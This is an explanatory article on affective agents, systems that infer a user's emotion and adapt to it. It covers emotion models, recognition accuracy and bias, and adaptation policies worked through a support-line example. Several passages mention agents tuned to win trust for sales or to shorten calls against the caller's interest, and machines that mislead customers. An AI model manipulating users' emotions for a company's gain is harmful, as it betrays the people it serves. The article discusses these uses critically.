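# Affective agents: systems that adapt to a user's emotional state, their aims, benefits and risks

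## What is an affective agent, and what is it meant to achieve?

An affective agent is an interactive computer system that estimates its user's emotional state and changes its behaviour in response. Examples include a tutoring program that offers an easier exercise when a student seems confused and a voice assistant that softens its tone for someone who sounds upset. Affect is the general word for emotions, moods and feelings. Researchers in the wider field, affective computing, have worked on such systems since the mid-1990s.

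For a long time most of these systems stayed in laboratories. Large language models, the neural networks trained on text that power modern chatbots, have since made conversation with machines ordinary, and some commercial models respond to more than the user's words. Google's Gemini 2.5 voice models had an "Affective Dialog" setting. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says that when the setting is on, the model attempts to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API*, a guide for developers of voice agents, lists the feature as unsupported in the next version, Gemini 3.1.

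### The loop

Consider a company's support line that an AI voice agent answers. A caller has paid the same bill twice and wants the money back. The agent asks for the account number a third time, and the caller raises their voice. An affective agent handles that moment in five steps:

1. It senses signals. The phone line carries loudness, pitch and pace as well as words.
2. It estimates the caller's state, a step that researchers call emotion recognition. The estimate can be as coarse as a yes or no. In *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of patients' check-in calls with a clinical phone agent, the researchers asked models to label a patient's turn as frustrated or not frustrated, sometimes from the audio and sometimes from the transcript alone. Estimates can be wrong, of course: people also raise their voices on a bad line.
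3. It chooses a response. The rule that maps an estimated state to a change in behaviour, whether a programmer wrote it or the system learned it, is the adaptation policy. Here the policy might drop the question about the account number, add an apology or transfer the call to a person.
4. It expresses the response, in words and in a tone of voice.
5. It observes the effect. If the caller gets louder still, either the estimate or the response was probably wrong, and the next pass through the loop can correct it.

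Rosalind Picard, the MIT Media Laboratory engineer who named the field, described the same loop in 2000, using the example of a computer that offers help at a bad time. The user ignores it, then frowns, then glares. A "savvy" computer would infer the user's dislike, stop interrupting, note the context and learn from the episode. Picard added that no such computer existed yet.

*The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, 2026) compares an affective agent to a control loop. A control loop needs a target, such as the temperature set on a thermostat, and an affective agent's target may be chosen by someone other than the user. The target need not be comfort. Argasiński's examples include a therapeutic application that calms its user, a game that keeps its player challenged and a training simulation that holds stress at a realistic level.

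*Spook the Machine* (2026) credits the phrase "affective loop" to the design researcher Kristina Höök, who used it to describe a two-way influence in which people express emotion to a machine and the machine's expressions shape what they feel next.

Many systems have only part of this. Some display emotion without sensing the user's. The Macintosh showed a smiling face whenever it started up successfully, whatever mood its owner was in. Microsoft's animated paperclip, the Office assistant of the 1990s, was worse because it displayed joy at people who were trying to get rid of it. Other systems only measure the user's reactions. Picard's colleague Matt Norwood fitted a coffee machine at the Media Laboratory with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the machine logged each press along with which of its 31 operating states it was in. A designer could learn from the log which error messages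 annoyed people most, but the machine didn't change its behavior in response. Picard thought it riskier to let a system use such feedback to adapt itself, since few systems at the time could do so without making the user's frustration worse.

Her earlier *Affective Computing* (1995) classified computers by whether they can perceive affect and whether they can express it. Those criteria do not quite identify affective agents, which are systems that change how they act toward a person based on their estimate of that person's emotional state. A tutor that detects frustration and silently sets an easier piece is therefore an affective agent, even though it never expresses affect, while a sensor that records a driver's stress for later analysis is not.

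### Representing what a person feels

A system needs a way to represent emotional states before it can estimate them. *Affective User Interfaces* (Salah and El Ali, 2025) describes emotions as fairly brief responses of brain and body, and moods as dispositions that last longer. Other people can't see either directly. Picard distinguished an emotional state from its expression, which is whatever the person reveals, deliberately or not. A machine records only the expression and has to infer the state from it. This is harder because people also produce the signals without the emotion, since a smile can mean happiness or merely approval.

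The simplest representation is a list of categories. Many systems use the "basic" emotions of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, so the caller on the support line gets the label "anger". Labels are easy to act on, but Salah and El Ali warn that emotional expression varies a good deal between cultures, individuals and situations, and that people rarely show the textbook expressions in daily life. The designer also has to guess which labels will matter. For a support line, "frustrated" is probably more useful than "disgusted".

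A different approach places the person on two continuous scales. Valence is how pleasant the state is, and arousal is how activated the person is. The shouting caller has low valence and high arousal, while a caller who has given up is low on both. Psychologists arrived at these scales by estimating how far apart pairs of emotion words are in meaning and then compressing the distances into two dimensions. The compression puts "depressed" and "bored" very close together, even though an agent should treat a depressed caller differently from a bored one. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much power or control the person has.

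The choice of scale affects what a system can detect. Argasiński put 20 volunteers through a virtual-reality rescue exercise with six scripted events, including an explosion, an aggressive bystander and a miscarriage. Ratings of valence fell sharply after every event, but ratings of arousal did not change. Sweat and heart signals changed only for the most startling events, which were not the ones participants found most powerful. Closed-loop systems mostly regulate on arousal, because bodily sensors are supposed to detect it, so such a system would have missed most of what people felt in this exercise. The study was small, used cheap sensors and included only unpleasant events, so it does not show whether the same is true for tutors or phone agents.

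Appraisal theories explain why someone is upset, which categories and scales do not. They treat an emotion as a person's judgement of events against their goals. In Salah and El Ali's description, the person checks whether an event is relevant, then what it implies for their goals, then whether they can cope with it, and finally how it fits their norms and self-image. The caller's appraisal is that they have lost money, the company is to blame, and nothing they do seems to help. That account points towards a remedy, which the label "anger" does not, but it requires far more knowledge of the situation. McDuff and Czerwinski reviewed the field some twenty years after it began, in *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents*, and found no commercial tool that recognised emotion this way.

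### Picard's programme and its critics

Picard (2010) traces her interest to a newspaper article she read over breakfast about the inventor Manfred Clynes and his device for measuring emotion from the pressure of a finger on a button. Her 1995 report defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She drew part of her case from neurology. Patients with certain frontal-lobe injuries feel too little emotion and take a very long time over decisions that others make easily, which suggested that emotion is part of reasoning and not just a disturbance of it. Her 1997 book proposed sensors in gloves, jewellery and clothing, according to *Thinking About Emotional Machines*, a review in MIT Technology Review. At the lecture marking its publication, Picard welcomed the sceptics and told them she had been one herself a few years earlier, according to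 MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential*.

In *Affective computing*, Picard (2003) answered six criticisms that the researcher Eva Hudlicka had written as devil's advocate.

Two objections to recognising emotion were that the relevant signals are out of reach or too vague, and that people express emotion too differently from one another. Picard cited an experiment in which her group recorded one person through four skin sensors for several weeks and told eight emotions apart 81% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. She cautioned that the software had to choose among only eight options for a single person, which is far from recognising emotion in general. Her better argument was that a partial solution can still be useful, as an imperfect weather forecast is.

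She answered the complaint that nobody understands emotion well enough to model it by pointing out that engineers had built useful vision systems without fully understanding human sight. She cited Disney's magic carpet as a counterexample to the complaint that a machine without a human body cannot express emotion believably. She thought it was harder to express emotion at the right moment, and gave the paperclip as an example of failing to do so.

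The ethical criticism was that emotions are private, so detecting or manipulating them is a fundamental breach. Picard answered that people do both to each other all the time, and often should. A boss who yells at an employee, for example, presumably wants the employee to notice his anger. This argument holds for the boss and for a caller on a support line, but it is much weaker for someone who never meant to show any emotion. Picard accepted that covert detection for bad ends was a different case. She also named some of the dangers herself, including machines that mislead customers or soothe away a useful emotion.

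Lastly, Hudlicka asked why computers should copy a human trait that causes so much trouble, when aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Picard agreed that some machines need no emotional abilities. She wrote that the aim had always been to make machines more effective, not to make them look "more emotional".

### What designers want from it

Effective at what, though? The answers differ, and each implies its own target for the loop.

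Much of the early work aimed to reduce users' frustration. *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) describes an agent that Picard built with Klein and Moon and tested with 70 users who had experienced various levels of frustration. The agent used a plain text box to assess how frustrated a user was and respond with active listening and sympathy. Although it could not fix whatever had gone wrong, its users afterwards behaved as if they were less frustrated than people in two comparison conditions.

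Helping people learn is another long-standing aim. In a 1995 report, Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that reads a pupil's interest, pleasure and distress. If the pupil is interested and playing well, it sets harder exercises. If it detects frustration and many mistakes, it slows down and encourages the pupil. Distress without mistakes is ambiguous (the music may be sad, or a key may be stuck), so the teacher may need to ask. D'Mello, Picard and Graesser later worked towards a version of the tutoring program AutoTutor that would respond to students' emotions.

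There are fewer good examples for safety. Picard's group wired a car to record drivers' muscle tension, pulse, skin conductance and breathing in order to understand stress at the wheel. The car measured stress but did not respond to it, so it was not yet an affective agent. Training simulations come closer. They aim to evoke the stress of a real emergency so that rescue workers can practise coping with it. An agent running such a simulation might therefore need to make its user feel worse.

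In health, Tim Bickmore built a conversational character for people on a month-long exercise programme. It asked how they felt, occasionally showed concern, and was open about its limits. Users rated it higher for trust, respect and likeability than a version without these social skills, on both day 7 and day 27. These ratings don't show whether the character helped people exercise, which was the aim of the programme. A more recent system, *MindMirror* (2026), supports the wellbeing of people who work at computers. It treats the detected emotion as a first guess, which the user can confirm or correct before the system stores it.

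Some affective agents are meant to increase engagement or sales. The computer game *Nevermind* changes its difficulty in response to the player's emotions. McDuff and Czerwinski also mention an animated estate agent designed to win clients' trust and liking in a property deal. The business stands to gain longer play or a sale, but whether the user also benefits depends on the game or the house.

### Lifelike or useful

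Nearly all of this work also aims to make interaction with machines feel natural, and many researchers treat this as the way to achieve the other goals. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 298 studies, argues that emotional intelligence makes interaction more natural and so raises trust, engagement and satisfaction. A reasonable argument for this is that people respond socially to computers even when they know computers aren't people, so a machine that follows social conventions should be easier to deal with.

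An agent can help people without being lifelike. The agent that Klein, Moon and Picard built had no face or voice and never called itself "I", yet it still seems to have helped. McDuff and Czerwinski point out that some jobs do not call for emotional skill, giving the example of air traffic controllers, who speak to pilots in a clipped, unnatural code. They add that lifelikeness can do harm, because an agent that responds to feelings may lead people to expect a competence or common sense that it lacks.

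Emma, a video persona that the Seattle company Nuance Labs released on 9 November 2026, shows how far the pursuit of lifelikeness has come. Three former Apple researchers founded the company in early 2025, and it has raised $50 million (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*). Emma runs on a "full-duplex" model, which takes in and produces conversational cues at the same time. The face and voice come from an actress, Courtney Goffney, because the company considers typical AI-generated expressions exaggerated.

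*Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (Nuance Labs, 2026) mainly measures timing. The company took 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations and compared when each system began its reply with when the person in the recording had answered. Emma's timing overlapped the human timing 89% of the time, compared with 35% for the next closest system. Some of the gap may be an artefact, since the figures for GPT-Live and Gemini Live include network delay. The score is a good measure of how humanlike the rhythm is, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or whether the conversation did anyone any good. Lifelikeness can also make people uneasy. The first users found Emma amazing and "a little unsettling", and Goffney told Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, that the experience was "so uncanny".

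A caller to a support line has paid twice and wants a refund. An agent tuned for lifelikeness would pause like a person and sound convincingly concerned. One tuned to reduce frustration would apologise and listen. One tuned to keep customers might offer a discount on next month's bill, but none of these responses would refund the extra payment.

Even a careful evaluation that rewards both calming the user and solving their problem has to decide how much each is worth. *EmoS* (2026), a framework for evaluating speech models, includes the case of a furious customer whose bidding documents have vanished an hour before the deadline. Its four-point scale gives full marks to a reply that calms the customer and solves the problem, in a voice that suits the words. A reply that deals with the problem but sounds cold gets 2, while one that attempts a solution but falls back on general reassurance gets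 3. With only an hour left, the customer might well prefer the cold reply.

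## How does a system infer what a user feels, and how often is it wrong?

An agent can calm a furious customer only if it detects the anger, which it must infer from words, sounds, images, and perhaps a pulse and a record of clicks.

### What the sensors pick up

Text is the easiest signal to collect. The simplest programs look up each word in an affect dictionary and average the scores. Salah and El Ali mention a dictionary that scores more than 4,000 words for valence and arousal. The results are easy to trace, but this method can easily misread "not happy" as positive because it scores "happy" on its own. Machine-learning models that process whole sentences are more accurate but harder to inspect. With both methods, a short message provides little evidence, so text works better for judging a whole session than a single turn.

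A voice carries more information per second. Software measures loudness, pitch and the spread of energy across frequencies in short segments of sound, then summarises the measurements statistically. Newer systems feed the recording straight into a neural network. Both methods can produce a new estimate of the speaker's emotion every few seconds.

Face analysis software finds landmarks in a camera image, such as the corners of the mouth, works out which facial muscles have moved and how strongly, and matches the pattern to an emotion. It runs in real time with cheap cameras.

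Heart rate and skin conductance mainly track arousal, so they are little help in telling whether a person is thrilled or upset. Most of the sensors that measure them have to touch the skin, and the signals change too slowly for some uses.

A system can also infer feelings from behaviour. On a web version of the support line, someone who presses "Submit" six times in ten seconds may well be frustrated, and the system has this evidence immediately, but the page may also just be slow. Gestures are no clearer. Salah and El Ali quote a list of bodily signs of anger that includes hands on hips, clenched fists, a pointing finger and crossed arms, but one angry person isn't expected to show them all.

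Combining channels helps, but D'Mello and Kory reviewed close to a hundred systems that do this and found smaller gains on natural behaviour than on acted behaviour.

### From a raised voice to a probability

No single signal settles what a caller feels, so the sensible output is a probability. Suppose that callers to the support line are frustrated in 20% of their turns. They raise their voice in 60% of those turns and in 15% of the others. Out of 100 turns, 20 are frustrated, and 12 of those are loud. The remaining 80 turns include another 12 loud ones. A raised voice therefore means frustration 12 times out of 24:

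P(frustrated | raised voice) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem. The 20% is the prior, the estimate before the evidence, and the 50% is the posterior, the estimate after it. Raised voices are four times as common in frustrated turns as in other turns, but the other turns are four times as common overall, so a turn with a raised voice is equally likely to be frustrated or not.

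If the agent labels every loud turn "frustrated", its precision, the share of those labels that are right, is 12 out of 24, or 50%. Its recall, the share of frustrated turns that it catches, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its accuracy is higher, at 80 turns out of 100, but an agent that never labelled a turn "frustrated" would also get 80 right.

A stricter threshold, such as counting only the loudest turns, usually raises precision and lowers recall. Which error matters more depends on the system's response. A needless apology does little harm, but a needless transfer takes up a staff member's time. Precision also falls as the state becomes rarer. With a prior of 1%, the same raised voice would indicate frustration only about 4% of the time, which is one reason rare crises are hard to detect.

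Besides loudness, the agent can use its own log, which records that it has just asked for the account number a third time. If half of all callers are frustrated at that point, the prior is 50%, and a raised voice lifts the estimate to 80%. If the line is bad and calm callers shout as often as frustrated ones, a raised voice is not evidence of frustration, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

Conati's *Probabilistic Assessment of User's Emotions in Educational Games* builds this kind of reasoning into a model of people playing a learning game. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. It infers an emotion from its possible causes, such as recent events in the game, and from its bodily effects. Each estimate feeds into the next as play continues. Conati and Heather Maclaren later developed the approach using a game in which pupils practise factorising numbers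 as they climb a mountain. Their network also represents the player's goals, in line with appraisal theory, because a fall means something different to a pupil who wants to win than to one who wants to learn.

However, someone has to supply all those probabilities, which is feasible for a game with a limited set of events but much harder for open conversation. The model also has to account for overlapping signals. Shouting raises both loudness and pitch, so a network that treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

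### Classifiers and language models

Conati's network and conventional classifiers both produce an explicit estimate of the user's emotion. A conventional classifier turns a recording into a list of numbers, and a small final layer converts that list into probabilities over a fixed set of labels. A designer can log the output, choose a threshold and test the component separately from the rest of the system.

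A chatbot built on a language model needs no separate component to label emotions. It takes in the caller's words or audio and produces a reply, and any inference about the caller's mood is implicit in that reply. The model may apologise without producing the label "frustrated", so a developer has no label to check when trying to tell whether it misjudged the caller or chose a poor response.

Developers can ask a model to label a speaker's emotion, but the answer depends heavily on the prompt. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. It tried five prompts and scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For Qwen2-Audio, the gap between the best and worst prompt exceeded 20 points out of 100 on 11 of the collections, and reached 49 on one.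 Even with the best prompt, both models scored below classifiers trained for the task on all 30 collections that allowed a comparison. When human listeners disagreed about a clip, however, the models' answers across the five prompts matched the spread of opinion fairly well. Both models are small, with about seven billion parameters each, so the comparison may overstate the classifiers' advantage.

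It is also unclear how much speech models use the speaker's voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested models on sentences whose words were emotionally neutral and on others whose words contradicted the tone. The models relied on the words and tended to answer "neutral" when the words expressed no emotion.

*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) examines unstaged mismatches between words and voice. It places the words and the voice of each utterance on scales of valence, arousal and dominance, and measures the distance between them. For OpenAI's GPT-audio, each standard deviation of extra distance raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25% when the model had the recording. Simple classifiers trained on the same measurements did better on mismatched utterances, so the measurements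 contained usable information. The classifiers had training examples while GPT-audio had only a prompt, which may explain part of the contrast. Such errors matter on a support line, where a caller may say "oh, wonderful" through gritted teeth.

### Where the "true" labels come from

All of these scores compare a system's answer with a "true" label, and somebody had to supply it.

To label emotions, researchers can ask people what they felt, either by giving them a questionnaire or by having them mark a point on a grid of valence and arousal. Self-report is the only direct measure of what someone felt, but people change their answers to look better, forget quickly, and sometimes can't put a feeling into words. Observers can also label emotions. Expert coders need 50 to 60 minutes to score one minute of facial video, so many projects pay online workers instead. A third method is to hire actors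 and use the emotion in the script as the label.

These sources disagree because they measure different things. The caller knows what they felt, the observer judges what the caller seemed to feel, and the actor's label is the emotion they were meant to portray. Of the 35 collections in VoxEmo, 28 contain acted speech, mostly labelled with the intended emotion. The other seven come from podcasts, television and online media, and are labelled with listeners' impressions. Only two collections have labels for both the intended emotion and listeners' impressions.

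Observers also disagree with one another. If one of five listeners hears a clip as neutral, two as angry and two as sad, any single label discards most of their answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the proportions (here 20%, 40% and 40%) when a dataset provides them.

Salah and El Ali rank objective measurements, such as physiological responses, as the most reliable source of emotion labels, ahead of experts. But Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that bodily measurements do not reliably distinguish one emotion category from another, so scientists rely on somebody's judgement of what the person was feeling. On their account, the accuracy that the field reports is agreement between judges. That seems right to me for named emotions, though a pulse can still be a fair measure of arousal.

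### What a face gives away

Barrett and four colleagues tested the common belief that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. They separated two conditions the belief requires: the expected face must appear reliably when the emotion is present and rarely when it is absent. These two rates correspond to the 60% and the 15% in the support-line calculation.

A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, the expected facial expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across emotions. A camera that detected every such expression would still miss about four episodes in five. Few studies report how often people make the expression without feeling the emotion, so that rate is mostly unknown. Without it, nobody can work out how likely a scowling person is to be angry.

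In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second produced a "Duchenne" smile, the kind with crinkled eyes that supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter was.

Posed expressions match the textbook versions of emotions more closely than spontaneous ones do, which is a problem for software trained on posed pictures. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* reports on a study in which even professional actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions, and similar expressions did not reliably correspond to the same emotion.

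In the review, the textbook expressions appeared more often than chance for every emotion except fear, so faces do carry some information. A modern network may also pick up other cues, especially if it has the context, but it still has to learn from labels that people supply.

### How accurate are current systems?

The most useful test of an affective agent is a live conversation in which users report their own feelings, but few such tests exist. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) ran one with 20 people aged 22 to 90, described in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*. Each person had two unscripted conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot that was meant to evoke a particular emotion. A vision model classified their facial expressions, while GPT-4 analysed their words every three turns. Afterwards, the participants reported what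 they had felt.

The table shows the results alongside those of Jing and Laban, who tested GPT-audio in June 2026. The tests offered different numbers of emotions to choose from, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Speech or setting | Source of the labels | Input | Correct | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted emotional sentences | Emotion in the script | Words and voice | 87–91% | Jing and Laban |
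| Dialogue from the series *Friends* | Observers | Words only | 60–61% | Jing and Laban |
| Dialogue from the series *Friends* | Observers | Words and voice | 54–58% | Jing and Laban |
| Unscripted online monologues | Observers | Words only | about 54% | Jing and Laban |
| Live talk with a robot | Users themselves | Words only | 45% | Dragut and colleagues |
| Live talk with a robot | Users themselves | Face only | 24% | Dragut and colleagues |

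The top row makes the technology look better than it is, because its sentences come from a small fixed set, each written to express one emotion, and a simple classifier given only the text could identify every label. On the *Friends* dialogue, adding the actors' voices made GPT-audio slightly worse. That dialogue is difficult partly because the emotion in a line often depends on what came before it, and the model was given each line alone.

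The face result is barely above the 17% expected from guessing. Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face" effect, in which people concentrating on a robot look serious and the software misclassifies their seriousness as hostility. Anger and disgust made up 62.5% of its readings. Among users who said they had felt attentive, it reported disgust in five out of eight cases.

GPT-4 did better with the words, scoring 45%, but a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 35%, because users reported happiness in 14 of the 40 conversations. GPT-4 identified 12of those 14, but missed seven of the eight cases of attention and seven of the nine cases of calmness. It also confused the emotions in a story with those of the person telling it, so someone who cheerfully described an old fright could be labelled frightened. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might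 well avoid that mistake, but it would still have little evidence to use when a calm person talks about nothing in particular.

The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the robot's understanding of their emotions at an average of 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second.

### Errors that fall on some people more than others

An average also hides which users the system misreads most. Salah and El Ali warn that software that reads faces can carry age, race and sex biases from its training, and advise buyers to check commercial products for them. Voice and text tools depend on language, and most of the resources are for English. In VoxEmo, prompting Qwen2-Audio to transcribe a clip before judging its emotion improved results on six of the seven collections of natural speech. The exception was Urdu, which Zhang and colleagues link to speech models' limited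 coverage of such languages. This evidence is tentative because there were only 400 Urdu clips.

Culture affects how people read facial expressions, even when no language is involved. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea took the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly a universal sign of fear, as a sign of anger and threat. Barrett and colleagues also found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. There is therefore very little evidence for claims that software can read emotion in any face in the world.

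The support line example shows how differences in speaking habits can lead to differences in treatment. Suppose that callers from one community talk louder, and raise their voice in 30% of their calm turns instead of 15%. The probability that a raised voice from one of them signals frustration drops from 50% to 33%. If the agent keeps treating every raised voice as frustration, two out of three of its interventions with these callers will go to people who weren't frustrated.

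### Is there a state to read off?

*How emotion is made and measured* (Boehner, DePaula and colleagues, 2007) argues that people make emotion through interaction. Someone often starts with a vague unease and works out what it is by expressing it and seeing how others respond. The paper therefore rejects the assumption, used in this section so far, that the caller is in a definite emotional state and the agent is right or wrong about it. It says affective computing treats emotion as information, a discrete state inside a person that a machine can extract and pass on intact.

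The meaning of an emotion also depends partly on culture. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied *song*, roughly "justifiable anger", which people feel when someone breaks a social rule, such as by taking more than a fair share at a communal meal. *Song* helps hold the community together, whereas Western anger tends to divide people. A classifier that labelled *song* as "anger" would lose most of that meaning.

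The support-line caller may likewise be only puzzled by the double payment when the call begins. The agent's behavior partly determines whether the caller becomes angry, so asking for the account number a third time helps produce the anger that the agent is supposed to detect.

I don't think this objection makes prediction useless. If callers who talk in a certain way usually hang up unless a person takes over, the agent can act on that pattern whatever the right theory of emotion is. But the objection is a reason not to treat the label as a fact about the caller that the caller has no say in.

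Boehner and her co-authors answer with designs that present the signal and leave the interpretation to people. They compare, for example, two systems that add feeling to written messages. FAIM films the writer, assigns the face to one of seven states and sends a matching cartoon. EmoteMail places rough black-and-white photos of the writer beside each paragraph and uses colour to show how long the paragraph took to write. It has no emotion labels to get wrong, and the recipient, who may know the writer well, decides what a frown beside the second paragraph means.

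Two of the team had also helped to build Miro, a wall display that turned office workers' answers to a mood survey into an animated abstract painting. It failed to transmit emotion because people misread it, but they interpreted it together. When one person took the display as a sign of stress over grant deadlines, the conversation that followed brought the two viewers closer to a shared sense of the office's mood. A later system, Affector, was designed to prompt that kind of conversation. It linked two friends' offices with a distorted video window. It had no model of emotion, and let the friends adjust the distortions until they found them expressive.

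These designs work because someone who knows the sender interprets what is sent. On a support line, only the caller has that knowledge. *MindMirror*, the wellbeing tool, relies on users' knowledge of themselves by letting them correct its guesses on screen. A phone agent could ask whether something is wrong, but a caller who has already given an account number three times may not welcome another question.

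## How does it decide what to change in its behaviour?

When an agent estimates that a caller is 50% likely to be frustrated, its adaptation policy determines whether it asks another question, apologises, keeps quiet or fetches a person. Developers build these policies in several quite different ways.

### What an agent can change

Wording is the easiest thing to change. An agent can add an apology, drop a joke or give one instruction at a time. *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents* also suggests matching the user's choice of words, as people do when they get on well. This is one of the few techniques available to a chatbot without a face or voice.

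A voice agent can also change how it sounds and how fast it talks. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for developers using its GPT-Live voice model, includes an instruction to speak at about half the usual speed by stretching the syllables, without inserting long silences. The guide treats patience separately, as a matter of when the agent responds. In its example, a fractions tutor listens mostly in silence, and any "mm-hm" must not suggest whether the pupil's answer is correct. This is sensible because an encouraging noise halfway through a wrong answer would mislead the pupil.

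Systems can now control their timing much more finely. GPT-Live can listen and speak at once, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-tutoring company Speak found the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did. Better timing is affective only if it responds to the user's emotion, as when a tutor waits longer because the learner sounds anxious rather than waiting through every pause out of fixed habit.

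Tutoring systems and games can change the task, usually by making it easier or harder. An agent can also hand the conversation over to a person or, as some chatbots do with distressed users, to another model. A handover is harder to reverse than a softer tone, which the agent can drop in the next sentence.

### Mirroring, complementing and changing an emotion

The agent must also decide how to respond to the user's emotion. It can mirror the emotion by showing the same one, or complement it by showing a different but fitting one, such as concern when the user is afraid. It can also try to change what the user feels.

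The company Hume AI combined the first two in its Empathic Voice Interface (EVI). Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* describes a model that matches the user's "vibe", such as calmness or excitement, but answers frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. Mirroring works well enough for a cheerful caller, but it would make the agent shout back at the caller who has paid twice.

An agent that tries to change a user's emotion is aiming for a particular result, and it can use either of the other two approaches to get there. An apology, for example, complements a caller's anger and may also be an attempt to reduce it. If the apology fails, an agent that only complements will keep apologising for as long as the caller is angry, while one that aims to calm the caller should count the first apology as a failure and try something else. An agent can also aim for something other than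 calm. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, a brainstorming partner lowers the pressure on a user who feels stuck, but a debating partner in the same guide is supposed to apply pressure by raising objections while the user is still talking.

### Hand-written rules

The simplest policy is a list of conditions and responses. OpenAI's guide to prompting its Realtime models includes sample rules for voice agents. One tells a support agent to transfer the call when the user seems very frustrated or asks for a person, when there is abuse or repeated failure, or when a billing dispute exceeds $50. Another gives the exact sentence the agent must say as it transfers the call. xAI's *Speech to Speech API* has a very similar list, which includes "severe dissatisfaction" and two failed attempts at the same task.

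Anyone can read such rules, argue about them and change them. Most of the conditions don't require emotion recognition. If the duplicate payment was $60, for example, the agent transfers the caller however calm they sound. A count of failed attempts is also far more reliable than a judgement about a voice.

The emotional conditions are vaguer. Samples in OpenAI's guide variously call for a transfer when the caller is "frustrated", seems "very frustrated", or shows severe dissatisfaction through profanity, repeated complaints or a phrase such as "extremely frustrated". Depending on the wording, the same caller might be transferred to a person or asked another question. Developers can adjust the wording, but the language model still decides whether a caller fits it. OpenAI also trained the model on a standard transfer tool, whose description tells it to act when a customer "expresses dissatisfaction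 with the call". Part of the policy therefore comes from training, which developers can't edit.

A rule of this kind also cannot use a probability. It treats a caller who is 51% likely to be frustrated the same as one who is 99% likely, unless somebody writes more rules.

### Expected utility

Decision theory offers a way to use the whole estimate. The designer gives each action a score, its utility, for each emotion the user might have. The agent multiplies each score by the probability of that emotion, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

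best action = the action *a* with the highest Σ P(emotion) × U(*a*, emotion)

Suppose that on the support line, offering help is worth +4 if the caller is frustrated and −2 if not, because a needless offer wastes time. Staying silent is worth −3 if the caller is frustrated and 0 if not. If *p* is the probability of frustration, then:

- offering help is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2
- staying silent is worth −3*p*

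Offering help is better than silence when 6*p* − 2 is greater than −3*p*, which is when *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%. After the raised voice, the agent estimates a 50% chance that the caller is frustrated. Help is then worth +1 and silence −1.5, so the agent offers help. The threshold is low because ignoring a frustrated caller is 7 points worse than helping, while a needless offer is only 2 points worse than silence.

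The same method works for other actions. Suppose transferring a frustrated caller to a person is worth +6, because the caller will probably get the refund, and transferring anyone else is worth −8, because staff time is expensive.

| Action | Caller frustrated | Caller not frustrated | Expected utility at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | −3 | 0 | **−0.6** | −1.5 | −2.4 |
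| Offer help | +4 | −2 | −0.8 | **+1.0** | +2.8 |
| Transfer the call | +6 | −8 | −5.2 | −1.0 | **+3.2** |

The agent stays silent when it has no evidence of frustration beyond the usual 20% rate. If the caller raises their voice, it offers help. If they raise it just after a third request for the account number, the agent estimates an 80% chance that they are frustrated and transfers the call. It transfers calls instead of offering help once the estimate reaches 75%.

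These thresholds determine when an error in the estimate matters. When callers from the community that talks louder raise their voices, they are only 33% likely to be frustrated, not 50%. Using the wrong figure makes no difference here, because both call for an offer of help. After the third request, however, the correct estimate for these callers is 67%, not 80%, and an agent that used 80% would transfer people it should have offered to help.

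The same arithmetic can be used to value asking the caller what is wrong. At a 50% chance of frustration, an agent that knew the answer would transfer the frustrated callers and leave the others alone, for an average of +3, compared with +1 for its best guess. A question that always got a true answer would therefore be worth up to 2 points, and the agent should ask only if the annoyance would take away less than that.

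Conati designed her network for educational games to help an agent choose its interventions by weighing how much pupils learned against how engaged they stayed. For open conversation, utilities are as hard to supply as probabilities. On a phone line, somebody would have to list the possible replies and score each one for every emotion.

The scores may also need to change over time. In a week-long study that McDuff and Czerwinski describe, people were delighted when a computer reflected their mood correctly and quite forgiving when it did not. McDuff and Czerwinski expected this patience to wear out with longer use if the system kept making mistakes and could not learn from them. If so, a score of −2 is about right for the first needless offer but becomes too small a penalty as needless offers accumulate.

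### The same estimate with a different goal

So far the scores have roughly matched the caller's interests. A company could instead give higher scores to actions that shorten the call, because longer calls cost it more money.

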